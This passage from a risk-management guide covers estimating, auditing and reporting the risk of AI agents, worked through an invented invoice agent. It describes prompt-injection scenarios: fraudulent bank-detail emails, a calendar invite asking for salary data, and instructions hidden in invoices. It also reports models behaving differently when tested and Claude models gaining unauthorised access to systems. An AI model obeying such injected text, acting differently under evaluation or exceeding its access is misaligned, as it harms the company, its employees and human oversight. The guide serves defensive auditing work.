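With p at 1% and n at 100, this gives the 63% already calculated for a filter that misses one attack in a hundred. A 1% rate is realistic, since Anthropic's browser agent once had that rate against an adaptive tester. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

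A company can use a similar calculation to put an upper limit on the failure rate when no test fails. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean tests would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. After 300 clean tests, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. For Opus 5's clean run of 129 browser scenarios, it is about 2.3%, so even if those scenarios were representative, as many as one attack in 43 might still succeed.

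Confirming that an error rate is very low takes many tests. To show that the invoice agent proposes a wrong payment in no more than one task in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 tasks with no wrong payment proposed. At 20,000 tasks a year, that would take 18 months of normal operation.

Neither calculation holds when attackers adapt. The first assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but attackers learn from failures and reuse wording that works, so it can understate the risk. It can also overstate it. Single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would have succeeded 38% of the time in ten tries and 99% of the time in 100. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63%. Some of the test scenarios were probably easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so further attempts mostly failed on the same hard ones.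 A company can't tell in advance whether its own agent will be easy or nearly impossible to attack.

The calculation for clean tests assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what the agent will meet. That is reasonable for ordinary invoices, because the company can draw them at random from last year's. It can't sample future attacks this way. An attacker looks for the unusual email that works, so 300 failed copies of old attacks give no upper limit on how often a new one will succeed. Prompt Sandwiching stopped nearly all known attacks before the adaptive search defeated it.

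Tests of an agent's own conduct may also be unrepresentative because the model may notice that it is being tested. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a reviewing model judged that awareness of being tested had shaped something Mythos 5.2 did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes behaviour, or in which direction. An assessor should therefore treat the 3.1% figure as a result from tests that the model may have recognised.

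A company that tests its own defences should give the testers full details of them and enough time for repeated attempts, as Nasr and colleagues recommend to AI laboratories. If the testers succeed, the company knows that the attack is possible, but if they fail, it has some reassurance without a numerical limit on the risk.

### A first estimate for the invoice agent

Every input in the following example is invented. A real assessor would replace them with the company's own records and tests.

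In the attack scenario, a thief posing as a supplier emails new bank details. The agent no longer takes account numbers from emails, but the message may persuade it to forward the change to the clerk with a note that the details are verified. If the clerk approves, the next payment goes to the thief. Suppose ten such emails reach the agent each year, the agent obeys 2% of them, and the clerk misses 30% of the false requests that result:

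10 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.06 losses a year

That is about one loss every 17 years. The other scenario is an ordinary error, such as a duplicate payment. The agent performs 20,000 tasks a year and makes such an error in one out of 10,000, and the checks before payment miss 10% of those errors:

20,000 × 0.0001 × 0.10 = 0.2 losses a year

Together the two scenarios cause an expected 0.26 losses a year. If losses occur independently at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.26), or about 23%. More than three-quarters of the expected losses come from ordinary errors, although security reviewers would probably focus mostly on fraudulent emails.

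A payment cap reduces the cost of each loss but not how often losses occur. If each wrong payment costs $30,000, the expected loss is 0.26 × $30,000, or $7,800 a year. If the company caps each payment at $10,000 and thieves settle for that amount, the expected loss falls to $2,600 a year. The chance of at least one loss is still 23%, because the agent is just as easy to fool and the clerk catches no more wrong payments than before.

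With the cap in place, someone else has to handle invoices above $10,000, and that person will make mistakes too. A thief whose bank details are in the supplier record could also collect several payments under the cap before anyone notices, so the company still needs the daily limit on total payments that it set when it cut the agent's permissions.

### Failures that occur together

The attack calculation multiplies the agent's failure rate by the clerk's. That is correct only if 30% is the clerk's miss rate for requests that have already fooled the agent:

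chance that both fail = chance that the agent fails × chance that the clerk fails when the agent has failed

The clerk may miss a much larger share of the fraudulent requests that get past the agent than of fraudulent requests in general. An email that fools the agent is probably more convincing than most, and the agent then vouches for the request. If the clerk misses 80% of these requests, the attack scenario causes 10 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.16 losses a year. The total rises from 0.26 to 0.36 losses a year, and the chance of at least one loss from 23% to 30%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

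Anthropic's test of hidden dangerous commands gives some direct evidence of this overlap. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the classifier missed, but they caught six. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks got past combinations of filters as well as single ones. Two safeguards are more likely to fail separately if they work differently. For example, a clerk who phones the supplier on a number already on file does not depend on the email.

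Agents that share a model can also fail together. Suppose a company has ten agents, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure this year. If the failures are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one agent fails and practically no chance that all ten do. If the only cause is a flaw in the model they share, there is a 2% chance that all ten fail at once. The expected number of failures is 0.2 in both cases, so an average would not show the difference. But a company with enough staff to deal with one failed agent might be unable to deal with ten. A shared connector, a shared account or a model upgrade that reaches every agent on the same day can also cause agents to fail together.

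A shared cause can also make a rate meaningless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found four serious incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or about one in 120 million. But all four happened in tests built by the same partner, who had connected them to the internet by mistake. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible, and found three of the four incidents, or one in 47,000. The second rate is more useful because it is based on opportunities for an incident. Even so, a company would learn more from checking whether its own test environments could have the same fault than from either rate.

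Basic FAIR does not represent such links, but *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* notes that other researchers have extended it with Bayesian networks, in which the probability of one event can depend on another. For the invoice agent, the agent's chance of obeying an email and the clerk's chance of approving the request could both depend on how convincing the email is.

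### Ranges instead of single figures

Nobody knows that exactly ten hostile emails will arrive or that the agent will obey exactly 2%. The assessor can express this by giving each uncertain input a low, a likely and a high value. These are also invented:

| Input | Low | Likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile emails a year | 3 | 10 | 40 |
| Share the agent obeys | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| Share of those the clerk misses | 10% | 30% | 80% |
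| Error rate per task | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Share of errors the checks miss | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| Cost of one wrong payment | $2,000 | $8,000 | $30,000 |

Where records are lacking, people who know the work have to estimate the ranges. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks several experts for estimates, turns each expert's uncertainty into a distribution, and combines the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the result many times with randomly chosen inputs. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025) recommends simulation for AI risks because historical data may be limited while expert judgement is available.

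A simple version for the invoice agent works like this:

1. For each input except cost, the software picks the likely value half the time and the low or high value a quarter of the time each.
2. It multiplies the inputs to get a loss frequency for that year.
3. It draws a number of losses at random from that frequency.
4. It picks a cost for each loss, with the same odds as in step 1, and adds the costs up.
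5. It repeats this for many thousands of simulated years.

With enough repetitions, the results settle at about these values:

| Result | Likely values only | Simulation | Simulation with a $10,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses a year, on average | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance of at least one loss | 23% | 41% | 41% |
| Average annual loss | $2,080 | $9,600 | $5,600 |
| Chance of losing more than $20,000 in a year | 0.2% | 17% | 7% |

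The simulated average is more than four times the estimate from the likely values, because most of the high values lie much further from the likely ones than the low values do. For example, an error rate can be five times its expected value, but it can't fall below zero. A manager who saw only the likely values would expect to exceed the $20,000 limit about once in 400 years, but in the simulation this happens about once every six years.

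With the cap, the company needs at least three wrong payments in a year to exceed $20,000, so the chance falls to 7%. (The simulation counts every larger loss as one of $10,000. This is slightly pessimistic, because a genuine invoice above the cap would go to a person.)

The simulation also helps the company decide what to measure next. Ordinary errors still account for nearly three-quarters of the losses, and their frequency depends on two things the company can investigate itself. For example, it could plant 100 errors among the payments the clerk checks. If the clerk missed ten, the plausible range for the miss rate would shrink from 5–40% to about 6–17%. The company could not use this kind of test to estimate how many thieves will write to it next year.

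Assessors should also check how a simulation summarises bad years. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* runs its ranking example 1,000 times and gets an average annual loss of $55,884 and a "worst" loss of $81,589. The "worst" loss is the 95th percentile of the results left after removing the highest and lowest tenths. That makes it only about the 86th percentile of all the simulated years, so roughly one year in seven would be worse. Because the most serious losses from agents may be rare and large, this method would leave out the years a risk owner most needs to know about.

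### The objection of false precision

There is good support for the objection that this arithmetic makes guesses look more accurate than they are. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) notes that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't track how often AI models produce false output, which makes frequencies hard to estimate. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses records of cyberattacks, software failures and AI incidents to judge what losses might cost, but treats none of them as direct evidence of how often agents will cause insurance claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that insurers will eventually build up tables of claims, but that these will go out of date quickly and hide differences between systems.

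The objection applies to the simulation too, because running it a million times adds no information about the inputs. Someone who wants an agent approved can also enter an obedience rate of 2% instead of 10% and get a reassuring chart.

But a manager who approves the agent without any figures has still made an estimate, because approval implies a belief that losses will be rare enough or small enough. Nobody can examine that belief if it stays unstated. Written figures give people something to correct, which calling the risk "low" does not. A reader can ask where the 2% came from, and a clerk who says that approvals are mostly a formality can dispute the 30%.

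A rough estimate can also be enough for the decision. At an average of $12,000 per loss, the $20,000 tolerance allows about 1.67 losses a year. If ordinary errors cause 0.2 of these, and the clerk misses 30% of ten hostile emails, the agent would have to obey about half the emails before average losses reached the limit. Rates of 2% and 10% are both well below that, so it matters little which is correct. But if 40 emails arrive and the clerk misses 80%, average losses reach the limit at a rate just under 5%, so 2% would be acceptable and 10% would not. The company would then do better to require a phone call for every change of bank details than to argue about the rate.

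The reply is therefore convincing for ordinary errors, which the company can count, and for comparing safeguards, but it is weaker for attacks. When the loss would be intolerable and its frequency depends on an adaptive attacker, the assessor should assume that the attack succeeds and estimate how much damage it could do with the enforced limits in place. If that damage is still intolerable, a low estimated frequency is not a good reason to go ahead.

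The assessor should round the results, say which inputs are guesses, and record the date and model version behind each one. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, the rate in Anthropic's sandbox test fell to less than a twelfth of its earlier level. Another upgrade could just as well raise the rate by a similar factor, so an estimate made for one model should lapse when the company installs the next.

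## Auditing permissions and controls

The estimate for the invoice agent assumes that a clerk checks payments, the agent can write only to known suppliers, and a daily limit caps the payments it proposes. An audit checks whether these assumptions are true. Someone who did not build the agent should do the audit, because builders tend to test the behaviour they intended.

### Two questions about each safeguard

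The auditor asks whether a safeguard would work as designed, and then whether it worked throughout the period. Suppose the mail server should reject any message from the agent to an address outside the supplier records. In November the auditor sends one from the agent's account and the server rejects it, which shows that the design works. But the server's change history shows that an administrator switched the rule off for three days in March to send a batch of statements. The agent could have emailed anyone on those days, and a test in November would not reveal that the rule had been off.

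The clerk's approval step can also run reliably but be badly designed. The records may contain a decision for every payment that year, even though the approval screen showed only the tool's name and a button, which was too little information for the clerk to catch much. An auditor who finds this flaw can stop there, since it hardly matters how reliably the step ran.

Some safeguards need more testing than others. A mail rule treats the same message the same way every time, so one successful test and a clean change history can cover a whole year. A clerk's attention varies, so the auditor needs a sample from across the period. A model's refusals are more like the clerk's attention, because the model may comply with a request it previously refused, so they also need to be sampled across the period.

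### Six steps

Wherever possible, the evidence should come from systems that neither the agent nor its builders can edit.

| Step | Evidence to ask for | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconcile the inventory | The list of agents, the accounts in the identity provider (the system that manages logins), and tool logs | An account or tool call that matches no listed agent; a retired agent whose credentials still work |
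| 2. Compare permissions | The approved list, effective permissions now, changes during the period, and records of use | The agent can do, or has done, something nobody approved |
| 3. Trace consequential actions | The bank's list of payments, the approvals and the task records | A payment with no approval, a late one, or no person behind the task |
| 4. Attempt forbidden actions | The result in the affected system, for each action alone and in combination | The forbidden effect happens by any route |
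| 5. Revoke access | The time of revocation and of the last request each service accepted | A service accepts a request after the revocation |
| 6. Try to alter the logs | The log store's permissions, and the results of attempts to edit, delete and pause records | An attempt succeeds, or records are missing |

### From the inventory to the bank statement

The auditor should export the list of accounts personally or watch someone do it, because a list prepared by the agent's owner may have gaps. The identity provider will not show every agent. Neelou and colleagues point out that agents bought on a personal credit card bypass the company's single sign-on, and that an agent using an employee's login appears in the logs as that employee. Network records and expense claims for AI subscriptions can reveal some of these agents.

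The auditor checks whether the invoice agent's account is in the finance team's group now and whether it was at any time during the audit period. An administrator might have added the account back to the group for two weeks at year end, giving the agent access to payroll again. An unused permission is not a failure in itself, but the owner should be able to explain why the agent still has it.

The trace should start from the bank's list of payments, because a sample drawn from the agent's own log can't include payments missing from that log. Software can match every payment to its approval and flag any payment that has no approval or has one dated after the money left. The auditor then examines a sample by hand to see who started the task, whether the payment belonged to it and what the clerk saw. Matching every payment matters because samples are weak evidence about rare faults. Even if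 60 sampled payments have no faults, the true fault rate could still be about 5%.

Many companies could not complete this step. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The platform may be part of the reason. On Amazon's Bedrock Agents, the record of each call identifies the agent's service role but not the person the agent was working for. Surapani and colleagues consider such a call more dangerous than one with no valid credential, because it looks legitimate. The auditor should record a missing link to a person as a failure even if the payment was correct.

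Even in a complete audit trail, a signed approval proves only that someone holding the clerk's key approved the payment, not that the clerk understood it. The auditor can plant false proposals in the queue to test how carefully the clerk checks.

### Attempting what the agent must not do

The auditor should attempt each forbidden action both by asking the agent to do it and by sending the request directly with the agent's credential. If the agent declines, the auditor has tested the model's judgement but not the control that should block the action. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may also behave differently during an evaluation. A direct request avoids both problems because no model is involved. For the invoice agent, the auditor could try to propose a payment to a bank account that the company owns but that is not in the supplier records.

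Combinations of permissions need their own tests. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside address. To comply, the assistant would have to read the salary from the HR system and then email it. A well-designed system refuses both steps without needing to recognise the line as malicious, because the user's task covers only the calendar and the request came from untrusted content.

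The example also shows why the auditor should try more than one route. A check next to the model can block the email, but a sub-agent that calls the email tool directly bypasses it. A check at the email service covers every route, but it receives only a valid token and an outside address, which don't distinguish this message from one the user wanted. A system with only one of these checks may pass a test by one route and fail by another.

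For the invoice agent, the combinations to try include:

- asking for one supplier's record at a time until the agent has collected the whole ledger
- proposing many payments, each within its own limit, that together exceed the daily total
- putting ledger data into the payment reference.

The auditor should also look for ways to bypass the approval step. Adversa AI gives a product at most 1 point out of 3 for controlling actions if a single setting or command can bypass approval, or if users can click "always allow" to create an exemption that never expires. Such exemptions accumulate, so the approval step may cover far fewer actions in December than it did in January. A list of current exemptions, with the date and author of each, shows how much the step still covers.

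The same test should include some legitimate requests, because a system that refuses everything would pass a test containing only requests it should refuse. Surapani and colleagues note that evaluations almost always leave out the rate of false denials.

### Revoking access and attacking the logs

Surapani and colleagues propose testing revocation with a scenario in which a user gives an agent access to a database for an hour but withdraws it after 45 minutes. Queries made before the withdrawal should succeed, and one made at minute 50 should fail. The auditor must also check what happens to a query that is already running when the user withdraws access.

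A service can fail this test even if the company has cancelled the token. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a customer support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling component, and the agent keeps using the stored permission decisions to reach sensitive account functions. The auditor should therefore repeat the test at every service the agent uses, and for any sub-agents. If the payment queue accepts requests for ten minutes after revocation, the company should count those ten minutes in its estimate of how much damage an agent can do before it stops.

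To test the logs, the auditor uses the agent's account to try to edit a record, delete one, pause the log and change an alert threshold. All four attempts should fail. Some companies also link their records in a hash chain, in which each record includes a short code calculated from the one before, so changing an old record breaks the chain. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain, so the company should keep a copy of the latest code on a separate system. Even an intact chain can't show that the records were accurate or complete when the system wrote them, which is another reason to start from the bank's list.

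Good logs do not replace the earlier tests. Neelou and colleagues found that 37% of the 100 products they scored did well on logging but poorly on the defences that prevent or limit harm. They also judged that 38% could complete an irreversible action before any monitoring was likely to react.

### Grades of evidence

An auditor can test the company's own systems but often has to rely on a vendor's claims about the rest. AIRQ, the scoring method Neelou and colleagues used, limits the credit a product can earn for each type of defence according to the evidence for that defence.

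| Evidence | Highest score | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly verifiable | 3 | Published tests of the control or code that anyone can inspect, with certificates as supporting evidence |
| Documented by the vendor | 2 | Technical documents that describe how the control works |
| Inferred from the design | 1 | Reasoning from what the product is, for example that a read-only agent has some control over its output |
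| None | 0 | Nothing to support the claim |

Neelou and colleagues found that only 17% of the credits they gave for claimed defences rested on public evidence. The other defences could still be present and effective. Neelou told Help Net Security that verification meant evidence from public sources, not vendors' confidential documents. A customer may be able to read those documents under a confidentiality agreement, and can test the product in its own systems. However, "public evidence" includes documented compliance, so the share of defences backed by a published technical test may be lower than 17%.

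The method is somewhat inconsistent. The table allows 2 points for vendor documentation, but Adversa also writes that a closed-source agent with strong, unverifiable controls can't score above 1. Adversa says it is highly confident in its isolation scores, but Neelou and colleagues list isolation of the agent's environment among the hardest defences to verify. An auditor who needs to rely on a sandbox should therefore test it.

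These tiers also apply to the product in its default configuration. A sandbox with published code could earn 3 points even if the company had turned it off. A company assessing its own agent needs to rank the evidence differently. The owner's assurance is the weakest evidence, followed by a written policy and then a copy of the current settings. A test in the company's own systems is the best evidence of a control's design, and records covering the whole period are the best evidence of its operation.

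### What a certificate covers

Vendors may offer a certificate when a customer asks for evidence. Three are particularly relevant to agents.

| Certificate | What the assessors examine | What it leaves open about the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's processes for managing AI | Which mailboxes and accounts the agent can reach |
| SOC 2 Type II | General security controls over 6 to 12 months | Whether the agent resists injection or has permissions it doesn't need |
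| AIUC-1 | Safeguards for AI agents, including adversarial tests | Whether the customer's own settings are safe |

SOC 2 Type II covers whether controls work over time, which a single test can't show, but it was not written for agents. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a venture-backed startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, which was written for agents, in 2025 with more than 50 controls. LatticeFlow AI reproduces one that requires safeguards restricting an agent's access and actions to "those consistent with operational context and declared objectives". Schellman, an audit firm, also lists testing for unauthorised tool calls.

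That requirement is right, but a vendor can't meet all of it for a customer. The customer's administrator put the invoice agent's account in the finance group, and an assessment of the vendor's product would not have found that. The auditor should ask for the certificate's scope. Fini, which sells customer service agents, describes the scope as a statement of which agent, channels, actions and data the certificate covers. If the customer wrote the payment tool itself, the vendor's certificate does not cover it.

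Neelou and colleagues found almost no correlation between vendors' certificates and the strength of their agents' defences when they excluded monitoring. The scoring may partly explain this, because a certified vendor with strong but confidential defences would still score low. Even so, the result gives buyers no reason to accept a certificate in place of testing. Clinton values ISO/IEC 42001 because a company with a live risk register and an executive risk council has somewhere to report a changed risk score.

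### Guidance from auditors' bodies and regulators

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, has an AI auditing framework that covers an organisation's AI strategy, governance and risks. The IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* add questionnaires for audit committees, risk managers and boards. These help an auditor find out who is accountable and whether the audit plan covers AI, but auditing an agent's permissions takes more detailed work. *AI Is Here*, the accounting firm Weaver's guide to applying the framework, suggests a simple inventory of each system's name, process, type of decision and owner. Those fields don't include permissions, so the invoice agent's entry could be complete without showing that the agent has access to payroll.

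ISACA, an association for technology auditors, has published material specifically on agents. In *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance*, Kale (2026) expects that most organisations using agents already have some controls, such as human approval, activity logs or role-based access. If so, auditors will spend more time testing whether controls work than checking whether they exist.

Among regulators, the EU has the most specific legal requirements for records. Surapani and colleagues explain that under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and people must be able to monitor, intervene in and interrupt them. The traces, revocation tests and log tests would produce useful evidence on each of these requirements. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular design for meeting them, and it covers fewer systems than people often assume. For example, an agent that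 screens job applicants is more likely to count as high-risk than one that matches invoices.

### Changes that reopen the assessment

An audit describes the agent as it was during the audit period. Five kinds of change should reopen the assessment, and each requires different tests.

| Change | How the company can notice | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | An unfamiliar name in the tool log | Permissions and forbidden actions, including combinations with existing tools |
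| Changed tool definition | A difference between the stored description and the current one | A review of the new text and any new operations, then forbidden actions |
| New data | A change in group membership or folder access | Permissions and attempts to leak the new data |
| New model | A new version number in the log | Forbidden actions requested through the agent, error rates and the risk estimate |
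| More autonomy | A higher approval threshold or a new exemption | Traces of consequential actions, and the stopping and revocation tests |

A new model is the easiest change to overlook because the agent's permissions stay the same. Anthropic's incident-response agent asked another agent for a code fix for the first time after a model upgrade, when nothing else had changed.

Many companies review their risk registers every quarter, so a change waits about 45 days on average for the next review, and as long as about 90. At 20,000 tasks a year, the invoice agent would complete nearly 2,500 tasks in 45 days under an outdated assessment. Clinton argues that a quarterly register can't govern systems that change faster than the company can document new risks, and suggests automating it. Neelou and colleagues recommend both quarterly audits and a new assessment at every major release. The quarterly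 review is a useful backup for catching changes that nobody noticed at the time.

It is better to hold a change until someone has reviewed it. OpenAI advises companies to keep a connector's new actions blocked until the responsible owner has approved them. Surapani and colleagues discuss a stricter approach for agents that can modify themselves. The system would tie an agent's credentials to a code calculated from its instructions, model, tools and memory, so that changing any of these would invalidate the credentials. They present this as a direction for research. Including memory would be difficult because an agent that takes notes changes its memory during ordinary work. A company could start with the instructions, model and tools, which should change only when someone decides to change them.

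### When the auditor uses agents

Auditors increasingly use agents too. In a 2026 podcast from the IIA, two guests from PayPal describe "swarm auditing", in which several agents work in parallel under human judgement. Clinton says that non-engineers on Anthropic's compliance staff have built agents that read vendors' questionnaire responses and flag changes the company should object to. Agents could be very useful for matching thousands of payments to approvals.

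An audit agent is also a security risk. It may be able to read every log in the company, and logs can contain text from strangers. Someone could hide an instruction in an invoice for the agent to report the payment as approved. The inventory should therefore include the audit agent, which should have read-only access and no way to alter the evidence. Someone outside the audit team should assess it.

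The audit agent may also share the invoice agent's mistakes if both use the same model. A different model may help, but fixed rules are better for anything that software can check exactly, such as whether an approval came before a payment.

Auditors should also check a random sample of the payments the audit agent clears by hand, because if they review only what it flags, they will miss any error it overlooks. They can measure how often it misses errors by adding, say, 20 payments with missing or late approvals to a copy of the records and counting how many it finds. Auditors remain responsible throughout, and the IIA's *AI Prompting for Internal Auditors* makes internal auditors responsible for ensuring that their use of AI follows the organisation's rules.

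An auditor's independence can also suffer without any AI. KPMG's *The Agentic Opportunity* (2026) urges internal auditors to become strategic partners in governing AI. Their early advice can prevent expensive mistakes, but an auditor who helped choose the invoice agent's approval threshold has a stake in its success, so a colleague should test the threshold.

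## Reporting remaining risk to management and accepting it

The assessor of the invoice agent now has a risk estimate, an audit of its assumptions and a list of things nobody has tested. The manager who must decide whether to accept the risk may have only ten minutes and may not know what a connector is. The report therefore has to be short but include enough detail for the manager to disagree with it.

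### A one-page risk statement

Here is a statement for the invoice agent. The loss figures, test results and costs are all invented. The loss figures come from the earlier simulation, adjusted for a new safeguard.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Decision requested | The finance director approves the agent for three months. It may propose payments up to $10,000, and a clerk phones the supplier before any change of bank details. |
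| What could go wrong | The agent proposes a wrong or duplicate payment and the clerk approves it. |
| Likelihood and loss | About a 30% chance of at least one wrong payment in a year, at $2,000 to $10,000 each. About a 5% chance of losing more than $20,000: 1% if the checks miss one error in ten, 17% if they miss four in ten. |
| Worst day | $150,000, the daily limit, if the clerk approved a full day of wrong payments. The bank might recover some of it. |
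| Safeguards tested | The payment system rejected every test payment above its limits. The mail server rejected messages to strangers, but an administrator had switched that rule off for three days in March. |
| Not tested | How many wrong payments the clerk catches, and whether staff always make the phone call. |
| Other unknowns | How many thieves will write to the agent, and how a new model would behave. |
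| If it happens | The head of accounts payable stops the agent, calls the bank within an hour and tells the supplier the same day. |

The same page sets out the alternatives:

| Option | Average loss a year | Chance of losing over $20,000 | Staff cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment cap | $9,600 | 17% | None |
| $10,000 cap | $5,600 | 7% | $6,000 |
| Cap and phone calls | $4,100 | 5% | $7,000 |
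| No agent | Clerks' own errors, not measured | Not measured | $60,000 |

The third row optimistically assumes that the phone calls stop every false change of bank details. The cap costs $6,000 and saves only $4,000 in an average year, so the company would be buying it to make a bad year less likely. A finance director who thinks that is poor value can argue openly for a higher tolerance.

A poor version of the statement would be "Invoice agent: medium risk, controls in place." The director could sign it or send it back, but couldn't use it to choose between the options, because it could describe any of the first three. It would also be true whether the clerk caught nine in ten wrong payments or only two.

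With the full page, the director can ask for a test of the clerk before approving anything, refuse to risk $150,000 in a day, or find out who is allowed to switch off the mail rule. The director can also tell later if the estimate was wrong. For example, three wrong payments in the first three months would suggest it was much too low.

A company with 200 agents can't expect managers to read a page on each. An agent that books team lunches needs only one line, but that line should still give a figure, such as a worst-case loss of $300 in a day.

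### How heat maps and words mislead

Many companies report risks on a heat map, a grid of likelihood against loss, coloured from green to red. Suppose "medium" likelihood means 10% to 50% a year and "medium" loss means $10,000 to $100,000. A risk is amber if both are medium and red if the likelihood is high.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Average loss a year | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | $90,000 | $40,500 | Amber |
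| B | 12% | $11,000 | $1,320 | Amber |
| C | 55% | $11,000 | $6,050 | Red |

A and B have the same colour, although A costs about 30 times as much on average. A manager who starts with the red risks would deal with C before A, even though A costs nearly seven times as much as C. Narrower bands make such errors smaller but don't remove them. A heat map can help managers choose which risks to discuss, but they need the underlying figures before they accept a risk.

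Words such as "unlikely" cause a similar problem. Someone could reasonably use that word for both the 30% chance of a wrong payment and the 5% chance of exceeding the tolerance. The company should plan for the first as a routine event but may only need a reserve for the second. The assessor can prevent this confusion by putting the number next to the word, as in "unlikely (about 5% a year)".

### Turning risk appetite into limits

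To enforce a statement of risk appetite, for example by stopping a payment, the company has to translate it into limits that software or a named person can apply. OpenAI recommends defining the required approval and a recovery path for each limit.

| Appetite | Limit for the agent | What enforces it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| We accept small payment errors | $10,000 per payment and $150,000 per day | Payment system | Ask the bank to return the money |
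| We make no commitments without a manager | No signing contracts or accepting terms | No signing tool, and fixed email replies | Dispute the commitment |
| We take no irreversible action without a person's decision | Deletions and payments wait for approval | The system that would carry them out | Delay the effect, so that someone can cancel it |
| We do not expose employees' data | No access to payroll | Ledger permissions | None, so no exceptions |

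The company can derive the payment cap from its annual loss tolerance. If the tolerance is $20,000 and the company wants to absorb two wrong payments a year, it can cap each payment at $10,000. The daily limit is harder to set. If genuine invoices total nearly $150,000 on a busy day, a limit below that would block legitimate payments, so someone has to accept that losses on the worst day could far exceed the annual tolerance.

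The tolerance also needs a probability. Any agent that can make payments has some chance of losing more than $20,000 in a year, so a tolerance of "no more than $20,000", read literally, rules out every such agent. The company might instead accept up to a 10% chance a year of losing more than $20,000. The agent would meet that limit with a cap (7%) but not without one (17%).

A ban on irreversible actions without approval needs a similar clarification. Sending an email is irreversible, so under a strict reading the clerk would have to approve every routine reply and would have less attention for payments. The company can approve the wording of the fixed replies once and require separate approval for anything else.

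A company can raise an agent's limits as evidence accumulates. Clinton says Anthropic usually enables an agent for a small group, watches its activity and then widens access. OpenAI prefers to grant extra authority for a limited time, and wants the company to document credible failures before extending an agent's reach.

### Who may accept a risk, and for how long

The person who accepts a risk should control the budget that would pay for the loss and have the power to stop the agent. That excludes the agent's builder and vendor, and usually the security team, although companies often ask the security team to sign off on the risk.

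The head of accounts payable could accept the invoice agent's risk if both the likely yearly loss and the worst single-day loss were within that manager's authority. A single-day loss of $150,000 probably exceeds that authority, so the statement goes to the finance director. If a loss could threaten the whole company, the chief executive or the board should decide whether to accept the risk.

Managers should consider harm to other people separately from harm to the company. The company can accept its own losses from a payroll leak, but its employees have not agreed to have their salaries exposed. A manager should therefore not offset the harm to employees against the money the agent saves.

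Management's acceptance of the risk should expire because the agent will change. Clinton advises companies to design for what models will be able to do in six months, not today. The invoice agent's first approval lasts only three months because nobody has tested the clerk. Any change that reopens the assessment, such as a new model, should end the approval early.

On the expiry date, the payment system should automatically withdraw the agent's permission to propose payments unless the director has renewed the approval. Without this automatic cutoff, people can ignore the date. A month's warning gives staff time to arrange another way of paying suppliers.

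When the approval comes up for renewal, the director should see the actual losses beside the estimate, and how many errors the clerk missed out of 100 planted in the queue. If the clerk missed more than about 28, the chance of losing over $20,000 rises above 10%, even with the cap and the phone calls. The director would then need to pay for a better check or withdraw the approval.

### Adding up the risk of many agents

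Average losses add up in the ordinary way. Ten agents that each lose $4,000 a year on average will together lose $40,000. Bad years are more complicated, because they depend on whether the agents tend to fail together:

standard deviation of the total = σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

Here n is the number of agents, and σ is the standard deviation of each agent's yearly losses, or how far they typically vary from the average. ρ is the correlation between any two agents' losses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together. For ten agents with a σ of $10,000 each, the standard deviation of their combined yearly losses is about $32,000 if ρ is 0, $74,000 if it is 0.5 and $100,000 if it is 1.

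Few companies have enough recorded losses to measure ρ. A more practical method is to group the agents by shared model, vendor, connector and account, suppose that the shared part fails, and add up the worst-day losses of every agent that depends on it. For six agents on one model, these losses might total $700,000. Six managers may each have accepted one agent's share without anyone accepting the total, so one senior manager should own it.

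If the total is too high, the company can lower some daily limits, upgrade one agent at a time or build a single switch that stops all six from making changes. Buying from a second vendor helps only if that vendor uses a different model.

Regulators see the same problem across whole industries. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* covers a warning from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The board warns that reliance on a few cloud, hardware and model providers could lead financial institutions to behave similarly and make a downturn worse.

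### The Medicare breach and the duty to tell people

The statement for the invoice agent specifies whom the company will call and how soon. A 2026 incident in Australia shows what can happen without such a plan. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

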